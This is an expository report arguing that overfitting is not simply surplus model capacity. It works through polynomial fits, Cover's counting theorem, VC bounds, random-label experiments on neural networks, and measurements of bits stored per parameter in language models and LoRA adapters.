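# Overfitting as Model Capacity Exceeding the Information in the Data

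## The claim that overfitting is surplus capacity

Overfitting occurs when a model fits features of its training sample that do not recur in new data, which makes its predictions on new data worse. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training algorithm sets by reducing the model's error on a collection of examples. A common explanation of overfitting is that a model with very many parameters can hold more information than its examples contain, and the spare capacity fills with noise. Teachers still give students this explanation. The lecture notes *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025), for instance, attribute overfitting to a model that is "excessively complex relative to the amount of available data".

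### Ten noisy points

Lukoševičius (2017) shows the effect in a short teaching notebook. The data follow one period of a sine wave, y = sin(2πx), plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Lukoševičius draws twenty observations at random positions between 0 and 1, uses ten of them to fit polynomials of every degree from zero to nine, and keeps the other ten to check the fits. The notebook fixes its random seed, so anyone can recompute the errors. The errors for six of the degrees, measured as the root mean squared distance between curve and observation, are as follows.

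| Degree | Coefficients | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1 (straight line) | 2 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 1,351 |

Training error is the error on the examples used to fit the coefficients. Test error is the error on new examples from the same source, estimated here from the ten held-back points. The straight line cannot follow a sine wave, so it has high error on both, which is called underfitting. The degree-nine polynomial has ten coefficients, one for each training point, and passes through all ten points exactly. It then misses the held-back points by more than a thousand, although every observation lies between −1.2 and 1.3.

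That number is so large partly by chance. Two of the ten training inputs lie about 0.00002 apart while their observed values differ by 0.34, so any curve through both must rise between them with a slope of about 14,000. With evenly spaced inputs, the degree-nine curve still swings widely between the points, but its test error is of order one.

Some of the error in the table is unavoidable. Because the observations are noisy, even the true sine wave misses new ones by 0.2 on average. Label noise is the uncertainty about the label (here the observed value of y) that remains when the input is known, and it sets a minimum test error for every predictor. Excess risk is the test error above that minimum. In squared units, which allow the errors to be added, the minimum is 0.04 and the line's test error is 0.41, so its excess risk is about 0.37. The generalisation gap is the difference between test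 error and training error, which for the line is 0.19. A predictor can have a small gap and still predict poorly. The constant's gap is 0.16, slightly smaller than the line's, but its excess risk is twice as large.

Definitions of overfitting differ on whether it must make predictions worse. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), which studies linear models with more parameters than examples, defines a fit as overfitted when its squared training error is substantially below the noise level. The degree-four curve is overfitted by this definition, since its squared training error is 0.012 and the noise is 0.04, but Lukoševičius found that it had the lowest test error of all ten degrees. This report uses the word in its usual sense, which requires predictions to get worse.

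### Counting information in bits

Comparing what a model can hold with what its data contain requires measuring both in the same unit. Information theory provides one, the bit, through codes. An efficient code gives likely events short codewords and unlikely events long ones. An event of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits.

Entropy, written H, is the average of that number of bits over all the outcomes of a random quantity. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy.

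Label noise can be measured in bits as H(Y|X), the entropy of the label Y once the input X is known. Suppose a yes-or-no label follows a fixed rule, but each label has a one in ten chance of being flipped. Someone who knows the rule and sees the input still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about each label. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If yes and no are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit, so the input provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label.

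A model that outputs probabilities can therefore be used as a code. Encoding each training label takes log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the sum over all labels is the cross-entropy loss that most networks are trained to minimise. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) adds to this sum the bits needed to describe the model. By this measure, a network that memorises its examples does not reduce the total, because the bits saved in encoding the data are needed to describe the weights.

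### Four premises

With these units the container picture becomes an argument.

1. A model can hold a limited number of bits.
2. The training set contains a limited number of bits of regularity, plus noise.
3. A model with more room than the regularity needs fills the rest with noise.
4. Noise held in the model worsens its predictions.

If all four are true, any model with more room than the regularity needs will overfit.

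The first premise is trivially true in one sense, because a computer stores each parameter with finite precision, often 16 or 32 bits. The usable capacity is much lower. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates it at about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on experiments with GPT-family language models. At that rate, a model with a million parameters would have a capacity of about 450 kilobytes.

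The standard statement of the second premise is in *Overfitting and Capacity Control*, lecture slides by Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) that draw on slides by the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They distinguish two kinds of noise. One is unreliable target values, as in the polynomial example. The other is sampling error, meaning patterns that hold in the training set only because of which cases happened to be included, and it occurs even when every label is correct. Their example is a network with 300 hidden units that learned to recognise six actors from 40 photographs of each. It reached nearly 100% on the training photographs, and pictures of its weights show random-looking spots, which Guerzhoy and Zhang read as accidental regularities of the small training set. The arithmetic fits the container picture well. Naming one of six actors takes at most 2.6 bits, so the 240 labels contain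 about 620 bits, while the network has 1,800 connections from its hidden units to its six outputs alone.

According to Guerzhoy and Zhang, spare capacity fills with noise instead of staying empty because fitting cannot distinguish real regularities from accidental ones, so the model learns both. Their remedy is a model with enough capacity for the real regularities but too little for the accidental ones. They note in parentheses that this assumes the accidental ones are weaker. If an accidental pattern is stronger than a real one, a small model will use its limited capacity to fit the accidental pattern, and limiting capacity will not help. The third premise therefore contains the claim that a model learns real regularities first and fits noise with the capacity that remains.

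The fourth premise usually goes without argument, perhaps because curves like the degree-nine polynomial make it look obvious.

### Two versions of the claim

"More capacity than the data have information" can mean more capacity than the total information in the data or more than the regularity alone, and people who use the phrase often switch between these meanings. Suppose we have 1,000 examples of the yes-or-no label above, and the rule behind the labels takes 20 bits to write down. A list of which labels chance has flipped takes about 469 bits more. Given the inputs, the labels therefore contain roughly 489 bits, of which 20 are regularity and the rest noise.

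Under the total version of the claim, a model overfits when it can store more bits than the data contains in total, here 489. Under the regularity version, it overfits when it can store more bits than the regular part of the data contains, here 20. A model with a capacity of 200 bits therefore overfits only under the regularity version.

Guerzhoy and Zhang hold the regularity version. The quantity that matters to the total version appears in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a study of grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but predicts new cases well only much later. The study divides the bits needed to memorise a dataset by the bits a model stores per parameter. The result is the model size below which memorising the whole dataset should be impossible. The third and fourth premises are still needed to show that models above that size predict badly.

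The total version also cannot by itself explain why a model with even more surplus capacity should do worse. Once a model has stored the rule and every exception to it, the labels contain no more information to store. A model with room for 5,000 bits therefore has no more noise to store than a model with room for 489.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) states that networks generalise well if the weights contain much less information than the output vectors of the training cases. This older claim is easily mistaken for either version, but it concerns the information the weights actually contain after training, not how much they could hold. Even a large network's weights may contain little information, and the paper's method limits the amount by adding noise to them. The claim also gives only a sufficient condition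 for good generalisation, so it doesn't imply that a network whose weights contain a lot of information will generalise poorly.

### The U-shaped curve

Both versions are meant to explain the same graph, which appears in almost every introduction to the subject. It plots error against model complexity. As complexity increases, training error keeps falling, while test error falls and then rises, forming a U. The table of polynomials roughly follows this U, with a bump at degree two, a minimum at degree four and a very steep rise after that.

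That example favours the regularity version. If we count capacity in parameters, the polynomial can fit all ten observations exactly only at degree nine, but Lukoševičius found that the error on the held-back points starts to rise after degree four, where the polynomial has half as many coefficients as observations.

The usual mathematics behind the curve splits the expected squared test error into parts. Roweis (2004), in *Overfitting and Capacity Control*, derives it by imagining many training sets of the same size, each with its own fitted model:

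test error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average of all those models' predictions and the truth. Variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around their average, so it measures how much a prediction depends on the particular training set. Inflexible models have high bias and flexible models have high variance, and the sum of the two is lowest somewhere in between.

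For least-squares fits like the polynomials, with p coefficients, n training points and noise of variance σ², the variance of the prediction, averaged over the training inputs, is exactly σ²p/n. In the example, each extra coefficient adds 0.04/10 = 0.004 of variance to the expected squared error on fresh observations at the same ten inputs, whether or not the coefficient is needed to fit the true curve. It also lowers the expected training error by the same amount by fitting noise. The container account is strongest here, because capacity can be counted in parameters, noise fills it at a fixed rate, and prediction worsens by a matching amount.

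The formula holds only while there are no more coefficients than points. Beyond that, infinitely many settings of the coefficients fit the data exactly, and the variance depends on which of them the training algorithm picks. Test error can fall a second time as models grow past the size at which they fit all the training data, a finding called double descent. Error still splits into noise, bias and variance there, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, but variance does not have to keep rising with capacity.

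### Networks that fit everything and still predict well

Modern neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples and can fit those examples exactly, yet many reach high accuracy on test data. By the reasoning so far, they should overfit like the degree-nine polynomial. General reviews such as *Machine Learning* (2025) now report this high test accuracy alongside the U-shaped curve.

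*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues against the idea that such networks have less usable capacity than their parameter counts suggest, because the same kinds of network can also fit randomly assigned labels. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels, and the paper calls it benign when the network also predicts well.

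Their argument also shows that a network can fit noisy data perfectly and still have low excess risk, though not a small generalisation gap. Suppose again that chance flips one label in ten. A network that interpolates has zero training error, and no predictor can get below 10% error on new labels, so the generalisation gap is at least 10 percentage points however much data there is. But the network's error on new cases may still be close to that 10% minimum, and its excess risk therefore close to zero, even though it reproduces every wrong label in its training set.

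Such a network has enough capacity to fit both the regularity and the noise, and it has fitted the noise, since it reproduces the wrong labels. The first three premises describe it correctly, but it predicts well. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* shows that in linear models with more parameters than examples, the best attainable predictions may require a training error close to the noise level or far below it, depending on how the noise compares with thresholds set by the prior distribution of the true parameters. In the second case, a model that does not fit the noise predicts worse.

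## Capacity as the number of labelings a model can fit

The first premise of the container argument is that a model can hold only a limited amount of information. One way to measure this limit is to fix N inputs and count how many of the 2^N possible yes-or-no labelings the model can reproduce under some setting of its parameters. A model that can reproduce all of them can fit any noise in the labels.

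### Two patterns per weight

The simplest case is the linear separator, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and answers yes if the sum is positive. Its boundary is a flat surface through the origin. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, used a theorem from combinatorial geometry to find the capacity of such surfaces. With d weights and N points in general position (any d or fewer of them linearly independent), the number of labelings a separator can realise is

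L(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding points one at a time. Suppose a surface separates N labeled points and we add a new point. If the surface can pass through the new point without changing the old labels, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the surface through the new point uses up one weight, so L(N, d−1) labelings extend in two ways. This gives L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1). Repeating the step back to a single point, which has two labelings, gives the sum above.

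A straight line on a sheet of paper has three weights, one for each coordinate and one for the offset. With six points, no three of them on the same line, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64 possible labelings. The counts for other numbers of points are as follows.

| Points | Labelings a line can realise | All labelings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 88% |
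| 5 | 22 | 32 | 69% |
| 6 | 32 | 64 | 50% |
| 9 | 74 | 512 | 14% |
| 12 | 134 | 4,096 | 3% |

The share is exactly one half whenever N = 2d, because the sum then covers the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. The share falls gradually around that point with three weights, but almost like a step with many. By Orhan's approximation for large numbers, a separator with 1,000 weights can fit about 99% of the labelings of 1,900 points and about 1.5% of the labelings of 2,100. It can therefore fit nearly any random labeling below two points per weight and almost none above, which is why Cover put the capacity at 2d patterns. Because a random yes-or-no label contains one bit, this capacity is about two bits per weight.

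Cover extended the result to curved boundaries with d degrees of freedom, such as polynomials whose terms are fixed in advance. Networks that learn their own intermediate features are harder to analyze this way. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi call the theorem a milestone but note that its approach has proved hard to extend (*Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, 2020).

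### Shattering and VC dimension

For networks, theorists usually use a coarser measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can realise every labeling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The growth function gives the largest number of labelings that the class can realise on any N points. It equals 2^N when N is at most the VC dimension and is less than 2^N when N is larger.

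A linear separator with d weights has VC dimension d, half of Cover's capacity, because beyond d points it can no longer fit every labeling, but it can still fit a typical one up to 2d points.

Once the number of points N exceeds the VC dimension, the growth function rises only as a power of N. Course notes by Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) illustrate this with classifiers that answer yes inside one interval of a line and no outside it. These classifiers cannot label three successive points yes, no, yes, so their VC dimension is 2. On 20 points, they can produce only 211 of the more than a million possible labelings.

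VC dimension need not follow the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues point to the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a high enough frequency can fit any labeling of suitably placed points. In commonly used networks, VC dimension is tied more closely to the number of parameters. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) covers networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. It proves that the largest possible VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W.

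Depth matters here because it lets a network store many labels in one weight. In the construction behind the lower limit, each of many weights is a binary fraction whose digits are the labels of different points. The first layer selects the right weight, and the remaining layers read off the right digit. The weights need enough digits to hold the labels, and those digits are set by hand. The proof does not imply that ordinary training would find such weights.

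### From capacity to a guarantee

VC dimension earned its place in learning theory because it limits the generalisation gap. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives the standard bound. Write V for the VC dimension and N for the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every classifier in the class satisfies

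test error < training error + √[ (c/N) × (V log(N/V) + log(1/δ)) ]

where c is a constant.

The square root has a simple origin. Take a single classifier, chosen before anyone sees the data. Its training error is an average of N independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average falls short of the true error by more than ε to e^(−2Nε²). Training, however, chooses after seeing the data, and may choose the classifier whose training error happens to be most misleading. To allow for that, add up the chances for all M classifiers in the class, which gives M × e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε yields

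ε = √[ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ]

so the root comes from the ε² in the exponent, that is, from the familiar fact that the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

A network has infinitely many settings, but on a finite sample these produce only finitely many labelings. The full proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size and replaces M with the growth function at 2N. The logarithm of this function is at most V ln(2eN/V) when 2N exceeds V, which gives the bound above, apart from constants.

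Specifying one of M classifiers takes log₂ M bits, so the bound compares the number of bits needed to specify the classifier chosen in training with the number of examples. This makes the container account rigorous in only one direction, because low capacity per example guarantees a small gap while high capacity leaves the size of the gap undetermined.

For an image classifier of ordinary size, the guarantee is empty because the bound on the error exceeds 100%. Suppose a classifier has 25 million parameters in 50 layers, roughly the size of the widely used ResNet-50, and is trained on 1.2 million labeled images. If its VC dimension is no larger than the number of parameters, which is a generous assumption, the square root is √(25/1.2), or about 4.6, leaving out the constant and the logarithm. The error is then bounded at 460%. With V equal to WL, which is closer to what Bartlett and colleagues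 proved, the square root is about 32. Even under the generous assumption, reducing it to 0.1 would take 2.5 billion images. Strictly, VC dimension applies to two classes, but the generalisation needed for more classes gives no better result. A sharper version of the bound for classifiers with zero training error drops the square root, which does not help when V is many times N.

These figures are based on the labelings that some setting of the weights could fit. Training might reach only a small part of that range, in which case the effective capacity might be modest.

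### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training standard image classifiers, then training the same networks again with the same settings on randomly drawn labels. Most of the work used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional designs that scan an image with small filters, and plain fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The errors below were measured with data augmentation and weight decay switched off.

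| Network | Parameters | True labels: training error | True labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

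The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, but on new images they did no better than guessing, which gives 90% error with ten classes. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of each image differently or replaced the images with Gaussian noise, and the networks still reached zero training error. Once fitting began, the networks fitted the noise images faster than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart than photographs of similar things.

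The result also held on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The full-size Inception V3 network reached 4.8% training error on random labels without retuning.

Fitting arbitrary labels takes few weights in principle. The same paper proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2N + d weights can produce any outputs on N distinct inputs of d values each. One can project the inputs onto a line so that they fall in some order, and place one unit's threshold just before each point. Each unit then affects only its own point and those after it, so the outputs can be set correctly from left to right, one weight at a time. For the CIFAR-10 images as Zhang and colleagues cropped them, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has.

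Regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, was the other candidate for limiting capacity. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the true labels with and without it. For the small Inception, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together lowered test error from 14.3% to 11.0%. For the network with three hidden layers, weight decay changed test error by one percentage point. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where test error was 22.2% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout (randomly silencing units during training), and 40.2% with none of them. Augmentation alone accounted for most of the difference, but it adds information as much as it limits capacity, because the altered copies show the network which changes leave an object the same. Even without regularisation,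 the network picked the right class out of a thousand about 60% of the time.

The regularisers did not stop memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. The small AlexNet was an exception, failing to converge on random labels when weight decay was on.

### What the experiment rules out

The two training runs in each row of the table use the same architecture, number of weights, optimiser and images, so any measure of capacity that depends only on these has the same value in both runs. For the small Inception, the gap between test and training error is 14 points in one run and 90 in the other. Class capacity alone cannot explain this difference, which must also depend on the labels.

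The part of the class that training can reach is not small either. If it were, the bound would keep the gap small for any labels, but on random labels the gap is as large as guessing allows. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the classifiers in a class can match random plus-and-minus labels on the actual inputs. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* derives a bound that adds twice this complexity, computed for the classifiers' errors, to the training error. For a class that can match every random labeling, the added term is 1, so the bound again guarantees nothing.

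These results don't contradict the theory, because a test error of 14% is within a bound of 460%. As Sterkenburg and colleagues put it, the mathematics is intact but its conditions are not met. Low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, though a network may still predict well without one. Random labels are one such source, and a bound that doesn't depend on the labels must allow for the 90-point gap they produce. This makes it too loose to be useful for real photographs.

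The results give much stronger support to the premise that spare capacity can hold noise than to the premise that this noise worsens predictions. On random labels every predictor has 90% error, so the memorising network has a huge generalisation gap but no excess risk. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomised, but a training set with more random labels also has fewer correct ones to learn from.

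### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

One reply predates the experiment by nearly twenty years. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) argued that the size of the weights matters more than their number. It replaces shattering with a stricter test, in which the network must be able to fit every labeling of a set of inputs with each output on the correct side by at least a margin γ. The fat-shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that passes. Small weights limit how sharply the output can change between nearby inputs, so they limit the number of labelings a network can fit with a margin, even if it has unlimited units.

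Bartlett showed that this dimension is of order A²n/γ², ignoring logarithmic factors, for a two-layer network of sigmoid units (smooth units with bounded output) with n inputs and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most A. This expression does not include the number of hidden units. A guarantee based on it can, in principle, differ between Zhang and colleagues' two runs if memorising random labels requires larger weights.

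The guarantee is still weak for deep networks. For ℓ layers, Bartlett's bound grows as A to the power ℓ(ℓ+1)/2, which is the fifteenth power for five layers. Zhang and colleagues add that it does not apply to ReLU networks, whose output is unbounded. They also report that in a linear method for recognising handwritten digits, better preparation of the images raised the norm of the weights (their overall length as a vector) from about 220 to 390 while test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. The comparison is rough because the weights multiply different features in the two cases, but it shows that a smaller norm does not by itself mean better predictions.

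### Capacity that depends on the data

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, accepted the random-label result but questioned the conclusions people drew from it. They defined effective capacity as the set of all classifiers that a given training procedure can reach on some dataset. That set is large because it includes the memorising networks, but the dataset determines which classifiers training reaches. They concluded that a notion of effective capacity that ignores the data is unlikely to explain generalisation.

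Their evidence is that networks learn real data and noise differently. They trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits for a single pass, from 100 different starting points. The network classified some real examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, which suggests that the easy ones share patterns. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. When they randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as it fitted the rest. Dropout could limit the fit to random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones, so learning patterns and memorising noise are at least partly separable.

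Arpit and colleagues also varied the size of the network. When they replaced some of the digit images with noise, they needed a larger network to reach the best held-out accuracy than they did without the noise. This goes against the advice to keep a network too small to fit accidental patterns. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise examples without disturbing what it has learned from the real ones. With random labels on CIFAR-10, they found no relation between network size and held-out accuracy, so the finding may be narrow.

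### When even the tightest class is too large

After 2016, many theorists tried to save the classical method by restricting the class, usually by weight size, to the networks that training actually produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, gave two reasons to doubt that this could work.

The first is empirical. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example, and calculated two of the new bounds for training sets of different sizes. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of nearly 5, because training on more data moved the weights further from their starting values. This mismatch was smaller when each update used more examples.

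The other reason is a proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that uniform convergence, on which the VC bound and its descendants all rest, can fail. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for all classifiers in a class at once. In their example, it fails even for the smallest class anyone could use. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and very many that carry only Gaussian noise. A linear classifier takes one training step from zero, which leaves a copy of each training example's noise in the weights. Its output on a training example, counted as positive when correct, is then about 4 from the signal plus 32 from the noise. On a new example, the copied noise doesn't match the example's own noise and contributes almost zero, so the output stays near 4 and the answer is still right.

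If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the output becomes roughly 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. The reversed set is exactly as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform guarantee has to cover both sets, so the error bound it gives is close to 100% at best, even though the classifier's true error is close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter produced the same failure in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way to distinguish points on two concentric spheres.

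Their proof covers only bounds that limit the gap in both directions, and it does not rule out success for networks trained with weight decay or for techniques that avoid uniform convergence. They only conjecture that deep networks in general behave like the example. The example also matters to the container account, because the classifier stores a great deal of noise about its training set and still predicts almost perfectly.

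### Later work

All of these experiments used networks that would not count as large today and image collections that are easy for current systems, but their main conclusion has lasted. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation of why networks that can memorise random data generalise on real data, and in 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues still treat the random-label result as the starting point of the debate. Some theoretical work has moved to guarantees based on a trained network's compressed size.

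*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) made the experiment more precise by training convolutional networks of eight different widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and recording which ones could memorise their training set within 100 passes. The width needed grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images for random labels, and as a power between 0.5 and 0.7 for random pixels when the training settings stayed fixed. The number of weights in such a network rises roughly with the square of its width, so a power of 0.5 would mean a constant number of labels per weight, as in Cover's count. By this measure, a trained network's capacity to fit arbitrary labels is finite and grows steadily with its size.

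However, the networks do not seem to store each label separately. Attri and Guth found that as the training set grew, a network needed to see each image fewer times before memorising its random label, whereas Arpit and colleagues had found that larger sets of noise took more passes. The two studies used different networks and training settings, and the cause of the newer effect is unknown.

Attri and Guth also trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same random labels and compared their predictions on new images. The predictions matched on the training images but differed on the new ones, while each network's confidence grew. Another 20 networks, trained on the true labels, made largely the same predictions as each other on both sets of images.

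## Capacity as the bits a network can store

Under Cover's count, a separator either fits every label or fails. One that gets 90% of a set of random labels right fails, although its weights clearly contain some information about the labels. Measuring storage in bits counts the information stored in partial fits. It also works for any model that outputs probabilities, including language models, which predict each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it.

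### Storing random strings

The usual method comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, a paper first released in 2025 under the title *How much do language models memorize?*. They train language models on strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits, and on average no code can be shorter unless it draws on knowledge of the particular strings. A trained model that gives a string x the probability p(x) encodes it in log₂(1/p(x)) bits. For n training strings,

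stored bits = 704n − (sum of log₂(1/p(x)) over the n strings)

This difference measures how much information the weights store about the strings. Anyone with the weights and the shortened code can rebuild the strings, so the two together must contain all 704n bits. Any bits missing from the code must therefore be in the weights.

With ordinary text, the subtraction would be ambiguous because a model can shorten the code for a training sentence by learning English as well as by memorising the sentence. Random strings contain no general patterns to learn. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, checked this by scoring 1,024 random strings that their models had never seen. In every run, the models shortened the code by less than 0.25 bits per string.

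A small dataset may leave part of a model's capacity unused, so Morris and colleagues train the same architecture on larger and larger datasets and take the largest amount it stores as its capacity. Suppose a model can hold 3.6 million bits. If it trains on 1,000 strings, which contain 704,000 bits, it can store them all, and encoding them with the trained model takes almost no bits. If it trains on 10,000 strings, which contain 7.04 million bits, it can still store only 3.6 million, and the average string takes 344 bits to encode instead of 704. The amount stored does not always level off at capacity as the dataset grows. Tan and colleagues found that when a dataset was several times larger than the model could store, training sometimes ended with every string taking more than 704 bits, which counts as no storage.

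### About 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. In GPT-family models trained on random strings, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Cover derived a capacity of two bits per weight for a single linear separator, a little over half as much.

Numerical precision had little effect on capacity. Models trained in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits per number, stored 3.51 bits per parameter, and models trained in 32-bit floating point stored 3.83. Doubling the memory per parameter raised capacity by 9%. Even in bfloat16, the models used less than a quarter of the available bits, probably because the last digits of a weight barely affect the predictions, so training does little to determine them.

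### Ordinary text and the peak in test loss

Measuring memorisation of ordinary text requires a baseline, because nobody knows the true entropy of English. Morris and colleagues divide what a model knows into generalisation, which is information about the process that generates the data, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the specific dataset. They use a second model, the reference, to represent the general process. For a text x,

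unintended memorisation = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

where H here means the length of the shortest code for x given what follows the bar. In practice, the first term is the code length under the reference, and the second is the shorter of the code lengths under the two models. If a sentence costs 90 bits under the reference and 60 under the trained model, the model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the reference also needs only 60 bits, the model has memorised none of it, however well it predicts the sentence. The result depends on how good the reference is, since a weak one makes ordinary knowledge of English look like memorisation.

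As the text datasets grew, unintended memorisation rose until it reached the model's capacity and then declined. Test loss, the average code length of new text, was highest when the information in the dataset roughly matched the capacity measured on random strings, and it fell with more data. Morris and colleagues conjecture that a model without room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this shared information is the general pattern. They called this change "grokking" in their 2025 abstract but dropped the word from the 2026 version. The word usually refers to a delay during training, not to an effect of dataset size.

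The location of the peak is good evidence that stored bits measure something real, because a number obtained from random strings predicted how models would behave on text. The sharing conjecture has less support, since the experiments do not test it directly and plain linear regression has a similar peak that can be explained without it. The result also poses a problem for the total version of the container claim, because test loss was highest where capacity and the information in the data were about equal and lower on both sides, including where the model had capacity to spare.

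### Two bits of fact per parameter

Models don't usually learn random strings, and they might store useful facts more or less efficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured factual storage with biographies of invented people. A program gives each person a name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, drawn at random from lists of known length. For instance, a birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years contains log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. The biographies are written in ordinary sentences, but only the bits that the model saves in encoding names and attributes count as knowledge.

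GPT-2 models of many depths and widths stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. The models could also use the stored facts to answer questions, such as when a person's birthday is, so these bits measure more than the ability to continue memorised sentences.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that transformers with no feed-forward layers, the blocks that process each token separately, still stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits each did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An ordinary model stored 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, which used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token.

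The composition of the training data had a much larger effect. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, models stored about 20 times fewer bits of the useful facts at 100 exposures. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced the gap to a factor of two, because the model learned on its own that the token marked text worth storing. A model that stores few bits of one kind of content may therefore still have room for more of it.

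### Small trainable adapters

Many people adapt a language model without changing its original weights. The most common method, LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. If W has d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs, its adapter has r(d₁ + d₂) parameters, where the rank r is the inner dimension that A and B share.

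Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a small frozen model with 2.2 million parameters and trained the adapters on the same kind of random strings. A transformer layer contains attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward matrices. The table shows how many bits each trainable parameter stored after a short and a long training run.

| What was trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
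|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
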